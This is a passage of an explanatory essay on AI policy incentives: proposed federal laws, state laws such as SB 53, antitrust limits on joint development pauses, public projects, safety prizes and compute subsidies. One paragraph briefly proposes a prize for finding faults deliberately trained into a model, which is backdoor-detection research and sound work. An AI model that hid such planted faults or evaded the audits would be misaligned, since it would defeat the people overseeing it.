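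Foreign rivals would not have to obey an American law. Amodei thinks that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American company trained four new models a year and each 90-day wait delayed it by 18 days, it would lose 72 days a year, and a 6-to-12-month lead would last two and a half to five years. If each wait delayed it by 45 days, the lead would last one to two years. Both estimates assume that Chinese developers keep their pace and learn nothing from American models. Amodei wants to combine the law with tighter controls on chip exports, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

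Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The ban would remove much of the reward for building such AI, as well as the competition to build it, at least within the United States.

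Anthropic's lobbying is a reason to doubt that it will fight for Amodei's law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October. By his account, the draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that Congress test this promise by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

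### State laws and federal law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already changes some incentives. Large frontier developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. These duties make it harder to hide a problem. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law therefore depends more on publicity than on fines, and it does not limit the speed of research.

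Federal law could override, or "preempt", such state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy, describes a White House proposal that would do this without creating new regulators. The proposal had not become law by July. Companies complain that different rules in each state are costly to follow, but replacing stronger state laws with a weak federal one would reduce the pressure on those companies. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state rules on matters such as content labels, but not on frontier AI.

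Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says this may improve the chances of a federal AI law, but Trump could veto it.

### What competitors may agree on

Companies could try to agree on limits without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

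*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists several ways companies could cooperate to make AI safer. They could test each other's models, share accident reports, exchange safety methods, write technical standards or agree to pause when a model proves dangerous. A joint pause carries the most legal risk because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic violation of antitrust law.

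The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives many joint research projects some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and companies that lose may have to pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review. A 2015 law set a precedent by letting companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law.

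The government could also reduce the uncertainty without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead wants them to issue new ones that cover AI safety. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Uncertainty may already have limited cooperation between companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, possibly because they feared the regulators.

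Antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, so one company can still pause alone. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, and obeying that law would not be a conspiracy. This makes legislation attractive to companies that want to slow down together but fear a lawsuit.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious of a private pause. Sellers that slowed their research together could save money and keep charging high prices for old models. Customers would lose a lot, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling very fast. Gan suggests distinguishing standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that an antitrust exemption could still do harm. A regulator with the power to end a pause would make it harder for companies to use safety as an excuse to form a cartel.

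### Fewer companies or a public project

Governments could reduce competition by allowing mergers or by putting frontier research into one public project. In most of the models discussed earlier, danger falls when there are fewer rivals, though Polborn's 2025 model is a partial exception. A cautious public project could spend longer on tests because it would not depend on sales, and voters could hold it accountable for harm that a company would ignore.

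But a government may care even more about winning than a company does. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany gave up, and a single American project might push China to respond with its own. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and a single project would concentrate power by design. If that project made a serious mistake, there might be no independent laboratory that knew enough to notice. The case for a public project therefore depends largely on who would control it and whether outsiders could inspect it.

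### Paying for safety and pricing computing power

Rewards for safety research would make that research worth more to a developer without reducing what capability research earns. In the earlier example, a laboratory could afford only one project, and it earned 4 from the capability project or 0.5 from the safety project. A reward of more than 3.5 for the safety project would make the laboratory choose it, and that project was worth 20 to society. If the laboratory could afford both projects, a smaller reward might be enough to make it add the safety project, but the reward would not slow the capability work at all.

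The sponsor of a safety prize must choose a result that it can measure. It could secretly train faults into a model and pay whoever found them most reliably, but a method that finds planted faults might miss natural ones. The sponsor should also require winners to publish their methods, so that a safety advance helps every developer. Part of the benefit would still be lost if better safety methods encouraged companies to go faster, as they do in Gan's model.

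Large customers could reward safety by buying only from developers that pass independent audits. This works if the profit on those sales exceeds the cost of passing. It is most useful when customers can check that developers meet their requirements, and weakest when customers care more about something other than safety. A government can also use its buying power against precautions, as the Defense Department did when it used its purchases to push Anthropic to drop restrictions.

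Changing the price of computing power is another way to change incentives, because frontier research needs so much of it. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023) modelled how this price affects competing developers that divide their spending between performance and safety. A higher price makes both training and safety tests more expensive. In their model, when the developers are alike, a higher price improves safety only if performance grows faster than safety as spending rises.

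They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, but subsidising a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes things worse. A government would therefore need to know how careful each company is, but every company would have a reason to exaggerate its caution.

If a government subsidises only safety research, it doesn't have to favour one company, but a company can use the subsidy to free up its own money for capability research. Suppose a company already spends 5 units on computing power for safety, and the government gives it another 3. The company could cut its own safety spending to 2 and spend the other 3 on capability. The government could prevent this by paying only for safety research beyond what the company did before, and by having auditors check how the company used the computing power.
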